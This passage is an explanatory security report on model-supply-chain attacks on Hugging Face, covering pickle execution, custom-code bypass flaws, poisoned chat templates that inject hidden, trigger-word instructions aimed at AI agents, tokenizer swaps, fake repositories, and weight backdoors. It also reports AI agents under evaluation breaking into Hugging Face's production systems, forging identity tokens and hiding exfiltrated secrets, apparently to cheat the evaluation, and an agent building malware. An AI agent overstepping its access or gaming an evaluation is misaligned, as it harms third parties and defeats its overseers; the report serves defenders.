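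Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon Web Services credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines. The attacker checked whether the credentials gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models through other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. At a small number of organisations, the attacker also listed the users, roles and access keys in the cloud account. The attacker could therefore have used a company's keys before the company learned of the breach the next morning and replaced them.

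## What opening a downloaded model can run

Several parts of a model repository can run code on the machine that loads them or add hidden instructions to the model's conversations. This is less obvious than with a package, which developers know contains code, because a model is nearly all numbers and looks more like data. The danger depends on which parts a repository has, which program opens them and whether the user has changed that program's default settings.

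### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many teams use it for model weights. A typical data file lists values, whereas a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Python carries out the instructions one at a time. To rebuild a table of numbers, they might work like this:

1. Find a named function that creates tables.
2. Read the size and contents of the table.
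3. Call the function with those values and keep the result.

Whoever writes the file chooses the function. The format doesn't limit the choice to functions that create tables, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. Python calls the function while reading the file, before the program loading the weights has anything to inspect.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes an upload of this kind called test-lora-weights. Loading its weight files ran system commands that collected information about the machine, read sensitive files and environment variables, and connected to outside servers.

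PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a restricted mode for reading pickle files. This mode has been the default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). It allows only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need, so it can block malicious functions that nobody has seen before. It also rejects harmless files that need other functions, and a developer may switch it off to get a model working. Programs that read the file directly with Python's pickle module don't get this protection.

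### Code that the user agrees to run

Hugging Face publishes two popular libraries for loading models: Transformers, mainly for language models, and Diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. If a model comes with its own Python files, its configuration file specifies which ones the library should load.

Loading a Python file runs it, so both libraries block custom code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. That code can then run before the library has read any weights, and it has the same access to the machine as the user's own programs.

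The refusal message in Diffusers, which Zaban and Shani reproduce in *FaceHugger* (2026), includes a link to the custom code and the setting that allows it to run. A developer can read the code first, but can also copy the setting from the message without opening the link.

Reading the code may not be enough either, because the owner of the repository can change it afterwards. Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found that with some ways of loading a model, the Transformers library read the configuration from one commit and then fetched the Python files from the newest one. If an attacker changed the files in between, the library printed a warning but still ran them. Hugging Face acknowledged the flaw, though Zaban and Shani don't mention a fix. The warning includes advice to pin a revision, which prevents the switch.

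### When the safeguard failed

In 2026 researchers published flaws in both libraries that let a malicious model run code even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off.

The Transformers flaw let a model's configuration file change internal settings that only the library should have controlled. A malicious value could make the library download and run an attacker's code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, blocks such values and asks for consent before loading this kind of untrusted code.

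Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that an attack worked only if the machine also had an optional package called kernels. The company that found the flaw counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the six months before the fix. The kernels package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, or one for every 136 of those. This rough ratio suggests that far fewer than 232 million installations were at risk. Each victim would also have had to load a malicious model.

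Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk, because companies often install kernels on the powerful servers that hold cloud credentials and private models. That is plausible, and the slow uptake of the fix supports the concern, since about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads were still of vulnerable versions nearly three months after the release.

The official record in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security traces the vulnerable code to 4.56.0 and gives a narrower range of 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, which is probably more accurate. Either way, upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the problem.

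The Diffusers flaws came from a misplaced check. The library checked whether custom code was allowed while downloading a repository, but selected the code to load later. Sometimes it selected code that the check had missed. In other cases, such as when loading a model from a local folder, it skipped the download and therefore the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) identifies this misplaced check as the shared cause of three variants, and Zaban and Shani found the same cause behind two other flaws.

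Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. Developers who followed the usual advice to leave `trust_remote_code` off were still vulnerable to both sets of flaws until they upgraded.

### Tokenizers

Some tokenizers need custom Python code, which carries the same risk as other custom code in the repository. Most are only tables and rules, but changing these can still do harm, because the tokenizer turns the numbers the model outputs back into text.

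Suppose a model's vocabulary table maps 3907 to "deny" and 8214 to "allow". An attacker swaps the two entries without changing the weights. When the model's answer is to deny a request, it still outputs 3907, but the user sees "allow". Comparing the weights with the originals would show no change.

A change to the tokenizer's table matters more for an AI agent, a program that lets a model take actions such as running commands or opening web pages. The agent acts on the text the tokenizer produces, so the change could alter an instruction after the model has generated it.

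### Chat templates

A malicious chat template can cause harm in two ways.

A malicious template in a downloaded model may be able to run code on the user's machine. Transformers runs a template's Jinja2 code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should stop it from reaching the rest of the computer, but some other software has run templates without one. According to JFrog, loading a malicious template in llama-cpp-python versions before 0.2.72 could run code. JFrog called this the only publicly known case for GGUF models, but that now seems out of date, because PulseAugur lists a critical 2026 flaw in SGLang, a program for serving models, that also involves a template inside a GGUF file.

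The second way doesn't require code to escape the sandbox. The template determines exactly what text the model receives, so it can add instructions that the user never sees. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because templates are supposed to insert text. The template can also add the instructions only when a particular word appears in the conversation, so the model will behave normally in a test that doesn't use that word.

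Templates are short and readable. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* notes that anyone who reads one can spot conditions that don't belong. It reports that in January 2026 Hugging Face had more than 180,000 quantized models, which are compressed to run on smaller computers. Only about 2,600 had distinct templates, so a reviewer who recognised the common templates could concentrate on the unusual ones.

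The reviewer would have to examine the template in the downloaded file, though. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

### What safetensors changes

Safetensors is a format for weights that avoids pickle's main problem. It has no instruction for calling a function, so reading the weights doesn't run code from the file. The file starts with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. A program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory.

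A safetensors file contains only weights. The other information the model needs is in separate files, mostly JSON, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains. An attacker can alter these files whatever format the weights use.

| Part of the repository | What it can do | Does safetensors prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Call Python functions as the file loads | Yes |
| Custom Python files | Run any code, if the user allows it | No |
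| Configuration file | Name custom code to load, or exploit a flaw in the library | No |
| Tokenizer | Change the text that goes in or comes out | No |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions, or run code where there is no sandbox | No |
| The numbers in the weights | Produce harmful behaviour that an attacker trained into the model | No |

### A fake privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An imitation soon appeared on Hugging Face as Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a nearly identical description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes what happened to people who followed the imitation's instructions.

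The instructions told users to download the repository and run a script to start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a command from a public website, and that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently. The attack didn't depend on pickle or a library flaw, so `trust_remote_code` and safetensors didn't protect users who ran the script.

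The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

Downloads may have been faked as well as likes, since a program can request a file repeatedly as easily as it can create accounts. The number of downloads by people is unknown, and many of those people may never have run the script. Pluto Security uses the 244,000 figure to argue that even a clumsy attack can reach a huge audience. The model's trending position does show that the attacker could get it in front of many users, which is worrying, but the download count is weak evidence of how many ran the script.

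HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories under another account, anthfu. Their names imitated popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The account had uploaded the repositories on 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer's report.

### An AI agent's uploads

On 24 November 2026 JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent had apparently built and published. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the agent was ARTEX, an attack tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

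The model had three ways to run the same kind of credential-stealing code: custom Python files, pickle files and a chat template. Default settings in current software block all three. Transformers doesn't run custom code without permission, PyTorch's restricted mode rejects the pickle files, and the sandbox in Transformers stops the template. A server that processes templates with ordinary Jinja would still have been vulnerable to the chat template.

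Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine as a test. It sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog's researchers could read them. Hugging Face was a practical place to collect stolen data because servers that load models are normally allowed to connect to it. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

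Five hours later the same account published a second malicious model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning because there was no pickle file to flag. The model depended entirely on custom code, so the default setting would have blocked it.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Only two were finished malicious models. Nine were tests of how software loads tokenizers, and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found those two empty, so there is no known victim.

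### The November scan

Düzgün's scan of the whole hub took place two days later, on 26 November. The five malicious repositories it found came from two accounts.

The first account, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models in GGUF format. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after the weights. Faisal (2026) explains in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio never read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the hidden program stayed inactive.

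The attacker changed the chat templates so that each reply began with a command that, when run, extracted the program from the model file and launched it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) stresses that chatting with the model did not infect the computer unless the user ran the command. The program could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

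The second account, timdedid, uploaded three copies of a small Qwen model aimed at security professionals. Their template added a false system instruction when a message contained a common phrase such as "What is". The instruction told the model to download and run a script, so the likely targets were AI agents that could run commands without asking for permission. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, and its purpose remains unknown.

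Reports differ on when the Mir2k models appeared. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Gigazine article, gives 14 and 16 November. The summary also says the first upload already contained the hidden program, but 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, says the files were clean at first.

All three agree that the attacker changed the templates on 26 November, which is the most important date for users. Anyone who had downloaded a Mir2k model before then and hadn't updated it would have had the hidden program but not the command to start it. The 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November therefore probably include many that posed little immediate danger. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library when Faisal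 wrote.

### Counting malicious models

Five malicious models among 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, but that rate may be too low. All five were GGUF models, and the scanner that Düzgün released looks for hidden data and suspicious templates in GGUF files. If the scan worked the same way, it is better to compare the five with the 226,310 GGUF repositories, which gives about one in 45,000.

The scan also covered only models that were public on one day, so it couldn't include the ARTEX models, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, or the fake privacy filter from May. A model that stays up for 18 hours can do harm and not appear in any later scan of this kind.

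Much larger counts usually cover repositories that could run code, whether or not they are malicious. All 36,697 repositories with their own Python code could run it on the machine of a user who allowed it, but most presumably have an honest reason to include it. A scanner's "unsafe" label on such a repository refers to what it could do, so someone still has to work out what the code does to decide whether it is malicious.

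In 2024, JFrog found about 100 models that took hidden actions when loaded. Most looked like harmless demonstrations, and JFrog judged ten to be truly malicious, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Security researchers often upload test models to see whether an attack works. The Next Web (2026) later wrote of "hundreds of malicious models" on the hub, but that count has no similar breakdown, so it can't be compared with Düzgün's.

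*Canary*, an anonymous project, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models with no false alarms. Its count is higher than Düzgün's but doesn't contradict it, because *Canary* doesn't give a date and may have counted demonstrations as well as attacks.

Attackers also use the hub without putting anything harmful in a model. In late November, JFrog found 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories that advertised fake tools for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how these pages led visitors through other websites to a command that installed malware. Some of the model repositories were empty. Counting all 201 as malicious models would multiply Düzgün's total by 40, even though none of them is dangerous to load.

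### How far scanners help

Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, compares the functions in each file with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found other functions that could run code but weren't on the list. The maintainers can add new functions to the list as they are found, but Python and its packages contain so many that any such list is likely to be incomplete. PyTorch's restricted mode is safer because it starts from a short list of permitted functions.

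In early 2025, ReversingLabs found another weakness in Picklescan through two models that contained deliberately damaged pickle files. Picklescan reported an error at the damaged point but failed to flag the malicious instructions before it. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the malicious ones would run before Python reached the damage. The models seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They were probably tests, since PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

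Pickle scanners also miss attacks that don't use pickle. In Düzgün's tests, neither pickle scanners nor antivirus programs flagged the Mir2k and timdedid files.

False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. A scanner that wrongly flagged one harmless model in a thousand would raise about 3,270 false alarms across the whole hub, compared with at most five correct ones for the models that Düzgün found. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 14 working weeks to review the false alarms. New uploads would be much easier to manage. At the 2025 rate of more than 3,000 models a day, the same scanner would raise about three false alarms daily, or more than 30 if it wrongly flagged one model in a hundred.

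Even a correct warning may not prevent a download. When Ali reported test-lora-weights on 5 May 2026, Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but it was still available to download. The warning appears on the model's page, so nobody sees it when a CI job fetches the model by name.

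## Takeover of names, accounts and services on a model hub

The fake privacy filter had to attract its own users, but an attacker who takes over a model name that people already trust gets its existing users, including CI jobs that load the model automatically. The attacker might steal a token from somebody who can edit the model, register a name that its owner has given up, or take over a service that works on many models. An intruder inside the hub's systems might not need to do any of these.

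### Stolen tokens

A Hugging Face access token lets a program act for an account without its password. Scripts and servers need one to upload models or download private ones. Anyone who holds a token with write permission can add a commit to any repository that the account can change. The commit appears under the account's name and looks like an ordinary update. Software that loads the model without pinning a specific revision then fetches the new files.

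Attackers already collect these tokens. The malware in the tampered Agent Framework releases, for example, copied Hugging Face credential files. If an organisation keeps the default roles and its 40 members each store a write token on a laptop and a server, a thief could steal write access to all its models from any of 80 places.

Hugging Face lets users create tokens that can only read, or that work only for chosen repositories. A stolen read-only token still exposes private models, but the thief can't use it to change what other people download. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company now also replaces its own administrators' tokens more often. A stolen one therefore stops working sooner, though this helps less against a thief who acts within minutes.

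### Names that somebody else can register

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that after an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model under the old address.

If the owner had only deleted the account, requests for its models failed until somebody took the name, and the outage could alert users. Users had no such warning if the owner had first transferred the models to another account. Suppose Beta Labs buys Alpha Labs, moves Alpha's models to its own account and deletes Alpha's. Programs that request `alpha/translator` keep working because Hugging Face redirects them to `beta/translator`. If an attacker then registers "alpha" and uploads a model called "translator", the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model. Beta could have prevented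 this by keeping Alpha's empty account.

The problem extended to cloud companies' catalogues. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On Vertex AI, these models had Google's mark for verified deployment. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they got the permissions of the model's endpoint, which could have given an attacker a first foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the code afterwards and don't report any real attack that used the method.

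Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered several models with reusable names. Customers of such catalogues could have received an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models without an owner, which it blocks from deployment. This leaves a gap of up to a day between scans. If the scan looks only for missing authors, it would also miss a name that an attacker had registered since the last one. Saraf and Balassiano considered the underlying risk unsolved when they published in September 2025. They had found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, but didn't estimate how many people ran the affected code.

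Pinning a model to a commit prevents an impostor from silently replacing it. The impostor's repository doesn't contain the original commit, so the download fails. If the impostor copies the original repository to include that commit, the user receives the original files. Keeping a private copy of the model gives the same protection and avoids the failed download. Signing would also expose the substitution if users checked for the original owner's signature.

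Storage names can pose a similar risk. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* describes how an attacker could have registered the storage name that Google's software would choose by default, received a customer's model upload and replaced the file.

### The safetensors conversion service

To help users move away from pickle, Hugging Face ran a service that converted old weights to safetensors. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains how it worked in 2024:

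1. Somebody entered the name of a public repository, which they didn't have to own.
2. The service downloaded the pickle weights and loaded them with PyTorch.
3. It saved the weights as a safetensors file.
4. An official account called SFconvertbot sent the repository's owner a pull request, which is a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

An attacker could have submitted a repository containing a malicious pickle file, and step 2 would have run the attacker's code. SFconvertbot's token was in an environment variable on the same system. With that token, the attacker could have proposed changes in the bot's name to any repository on the hub.

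HiddenLayer's test code made the live service contact an outside server, so an attacker could probably have sent the token out the same way. The researchers didn't take the token. They also argued that malicious code could remain in the service and alter every later conversion, but they tested this only on an imitation they had built. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* adds that people who converted private repositories had to enter their own tokens, which an attacker could also have stolen.

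SFconvertbot could only propose changes, so an owner still had to accept them. Many did, because the account was official and the change was supposed to improve security. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had both accepted some. HiddenLayer found that, among the companies' most downloaded models, those with accepted changes had more than 16 million downloads in a month. These figures measure how far a malicious change could have spread. HiddenLayer didn't identify a tampered model, though it couldn't rule out earlier misuse.

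An owner can't judge a file of weights by reading it. But a conversion shouldn't change any of the values, so a program could load both files safely and compare every value, and the owner could reject the pull request if any differed.

Before HiddenLayer's test, Trail of Bits' March 2023 audit, *EleutherAI Security Assessment*, had listed the conversion program as vulnerable to code hidden in a model. The program warned people who ran it on their own computers, but the online service used the same code to open files from strangers.

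HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing so that the company could add safeguards or shut the service down, but HiddenLayer's article doesn't describe a repair. For a full fix, the service has to read pickle files in PyTorch's restricted mode, and the bot's token has to be on a separate system that never opens untrusted files. With only the first change, a new flaw in the restricted mode could expose the token again.

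### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI (2026), AI agents it was evaluating reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. The agents were active from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and published a much longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

The intruders gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an Italian IT company's summary of that timeline, reports that they took over an automated GitHub account that could change files in the company's repositories and open pull requests. They then opened a pull request to probe the continuous integration (CI) pipeline. Many CI services test a proposed change before anyone accepts it, so a pull request can run code on a build machine even if nobody merges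 it.

Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its CI jobs. But the agents had the kind of access an attacker needs to tamper with releases. In LiteLLM's October breach, the attacker used control of the source repositories to replace the release instructions.

### "Verified clean" and "no evidence of tampering"

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 described container images and published packages as "verified clean", whereas it reported "no evidence of tampering" for public models, datasets and Spaces.

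The first phrase refers to a comparison in which, according to noze, the published packages and images matched the digests that Hugging Face expected. A replaced file would have failed this test, as Codecov's altered script did, unless the agents could also edit the list of expected digests.

If the agents had altered the source before a build, the package's digest would still have matched, as it did for the tampered Orion updates. The result therefore also depends on the review of commits and CI jobs. A comparison made after 13 July could also miss a file that the agents had replaced and then restored, as may have happened during the Codecov attack. This is unlikely for Hugging Face's Python packages, because PyPI doesn't let a publisher replace a file under the same name. Such a swap is easier with container images, because a publisher can point an existing tag to a different image.

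Public models are harder to verify this way because their repositories belong to millions of other people and companies, who change them constantly. A new digest usually means only that the owner made an update. Hugging Face has to look for changes that the owners didn't make, and how well it can find them depends on how complete its logs are.

The 27 July reconstruction was firmer about models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from it, according to which the only customer content accessed was five datasets, and no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Hugging Face was still assessing on 16 July whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, so it had better grounds for a definite statement by 27 July.

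The statement still depends on what the investigators could recover and interpret. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in the agents' encoded traffic, and investigators found the rest only after working out the encoding. The agents had also obtained a key that let them create valid identity tokens, so a log entry under a legitimate identity wouldn't prove who had made a change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such results "bounded findings" and points out that write access can exist even if nobody ships an unauthorised package.

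Tampering with public models seems unlikely. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that both companies regard the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation, and the five datasets appear to have contained its challenges and solutions. Changing other people's models wouldn't have helped the agents find those. However, OpenAI later reported that the agents had also run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

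### What outsiders could confirm

At the end of July, noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had confirmed Hugging Face's description of the incident. Hugging Face had brought in outside specialists, but the reconstruction of events was the company's own.

OpenAI's August report is a useful second source. The company says CrowdStrike and other outside advisers helped it check its understanding of the incident. But OpenAI's agents had caused the intrusion, and its report couldn't replace an examination of the models on the hub.

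The security researchers behind SC Media's report recovered their own evidence, 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories on the hub. The uploads covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so the files can confirm part of the story but can't rule out other activity.

Ordinary users can test some of Hugging Face's conclusions too:

| Part of the hub | What Hugging Face reported | What an outsider can do |
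|---|---|---|
| Packages and container images | They match the expected digests | Compare them with copies downloaded before 9 July |
| Source code and CI jobs | No unauthorised commits, branches or changes to CI jobs | Inspect the public repositories, but not the private ones or the access logs |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering, later "not affected" | Compare the same commit with an earlier copy, one repository at a time |

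To check whether a model was altered, a user needs a copy of it, or at least a record of its digests, from before the intrusion. They can then download the same commit again and compare the digests. If they match, the hub is serving that user the same files as before. Comparing the old copy with the newest version is less useful, because the owner may have changed the model legitimately.

A group of users could check more models at random. If somebody had altered 1% of all models, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered model. But if an intruder had altered only one model out of three million, the chance would be one in 10,000. Sampling can therefore provide good evidence against mass tampering, but very little against an attack on one chosen model. Checking the most popular models first would protect more users, though an attacker might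 target a model that only a few companies use.

### Theft and tampering in October 2026

At least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Wiz, as reported in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The attackers mostly wanted customers' environment variables, especially keys for AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group.

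Wiz traced the use of two customers' stolen keys. Somebody tested each key within half an hour of the theft. One then received 14 to 120 requests a day, probably to check that it still worked, and on the fourth day a run of about 800,000 requests began. The other went unused for a week, then received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz estimated that the two cases cost more than $100,000 in total at list prices. Replacing the keys on the second day would have avoided nearly all of that cost.

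The victims of this theft lost keys and money, but nobody had changed the models they were using. Theft is also harder to confirm than tampering. Investigators can detect tampering by comparing a file with the original, but copying leaves the file unchanged, so they usually need logs to find out whether it happened.

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies, had to revise its account of an intrusion it detected on 6 October. It at first found no evidence that the attacker had reached models or training data. Its investigation later established that the attacker had in some cases accessed datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The revision concerned theft and doesn't mean that Hugging Face's early statement about tampering was wrong, but it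 shows that a finding of "no evidence" can change as an investigation continues.

On 24 October an attacker broke into Fireworks again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted some of its servers, and gained access to tens of thousands of files. The note-taking company Notion was one of the affected customers. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that the attacker obtained conversations with Notion's AI from about 1% of its users.

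For Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, theft led to tampering. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) describes what followed:

1. The attacker used the key to copy records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agents. The key was read-only, so the attacker couldn't change anything in the bucket.
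2. Some records contained other credentials, which opened several of Cursor's internal tools.
3. The attacker also obtained an internal credential that could add files to the marketplace from which Cursor users install extensions.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used it to publish altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for the editor.

The read-only key worked as intended, but it couldn't protect other systems whose credentials were in the bucket. Deleting credentials from the records before sharing them would have broken the chain at the second step.

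The altered extension was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each computer. This failed on many computers because of programming errors and missing administrator rights, but the extension still sent information about them to the attacker.

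Outsiders could verify this tampering much more easily than the absence of tampering at Hugging Face, because they had the altered file. The security company Phorion found code that the attacker had inserted before the extension's normal contents. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft published its own analysis on 30 October and found no malicious copy in its extension marketplace or on npm.

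Reports disagree about where an attacker planted altered copies of the Claude Code extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) says Phorion found the altered version on Open VSX, a public source of extensions for Cursor and similar editors. Cursor's later incident report, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, says the attacker put the copies directly into the cache behind Cursor's own marketplace, and that Open VSX and Anthropic's original extension were not compromised. Cursor's account is probably right, since the company had investigated its own systems by then. If so, comparing the extension in Cursor's cache with the publisher's original would have revealed the change.

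## How tampering in one model passes to models made from it

Developers often make a new model by adapting an existing one, because training a large model from scratch costs far more. People who use the new model may therefore be exposed to tampering in an older one that they never downloaded. Software dependencies create a similar risk, but a dependency remains a separate package with its own name and version, so an administrator can search for it. The older model's weights become part of the new model, so there is usually no separate file to find.

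### Five kinds of descendant

- **Fine-tuned models.** A developer continues the training on new examples, which changes the weights, often only slightly.
- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small extra set of weights that adjusts a model's behaviour. Developers can publish it alone, and users load it together with the original model.
- **Merged models.** A developer combines the weights of two or more models, usually by some form of weighted average.
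- **Quantised copies.** A developer stores each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on a smaller computer.
- **Distilled models.** A developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. It can learn the same behaviour without containing any of the original's weights.

Anyone who uses an adapter also has the original model's files, so a recall that lists the digests of those files can reach that person. The other four kinds of derived model are new files with new digests, so a recall by digest misses them even when the weights have hardly changed.

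Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured how similar models are on a scale where 1 means nearly identical and 0 means unrelated. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, scored 0.9998 against its parent. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The digests of a parent and its descendant do not resemble each other.

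Signatures don't help here either. A developer might fine-tune a tampered model in good faith and sign the result. The signature would be valid, because the developer did approve that file.

### How large the families get

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the declared relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, one of its examples, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised copies. Only two, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Elsewhere on the hub, some lines of descent were nearly 40 generations long.

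Other families are far larger. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) counted about 17,500 models in the group around Mistral-7B.

Alibaba's Qwen models have even more descendants. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its hub. Alibaba may have included models hosted elsewhere, since it also has its own hub, ModelScope.

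Hugging Face's own figures are hard to reconcile too. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base and more than 200,000 repositories had a Qwen tag. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research (2026), puts the family's growth at roughly 180 to 210 repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. Subtracting that growth from 151,448 leaves 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026, no more than the count six months earlier. Hugging Face may have changed its counting method, or owners may have deleted many models.

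Many users get their models from an intermediary instead of the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the account lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6%. lmstudio-community republishes other developers' models in compressed form. An attacker who took over an account like this could tamper with copies of many developers' models without touching the originals.

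### What happens to code and templates

Malicious code passes to a derived model only if the person making that model copies the file containing the code. Programs that convert a model to GGUF write a new file from its weights, configuration and tokenizer. They leave out custom Python files and any malicious instructions in a pickle file, although loading the pickle file may already have run those instructions on the machine doing the conversion.

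Chat templates are more likely to survive, because conversion programs normally copy the template into the GGUF file and fine-tuning tools usually save it with the new model. A poisoned template can therefore reach many derived models whose makers never looked at it.

A descendant model can run its parent's code without containing a copy if its configuration file refers to Python files in the parent's repository. An attacker who took over that repository could change what the descendant runs.

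The Windows program in the Mir2k models was attached after the weights, so it would probably not survive another conversion. Düzgün's free scanner, GGUF Radar, can also write a clean copy of a file with the original weights, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*. This removes an attached program but would leave any behaviour an attacker had trained into the weights.

Tampering can also start in a derived model whose parent is clean. One of the Mir2k models was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, according to HeadTopics. The name suggests a quantised copy of an "abliterated" Qwen model, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. But the name may be misleading, because 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the account used the names of popular models that had not yet come out.

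### Behaviour planted in the weights

An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers also call this a backdoor, but it consists of changes to the weights, so there is no malicious file or line of code to delete.

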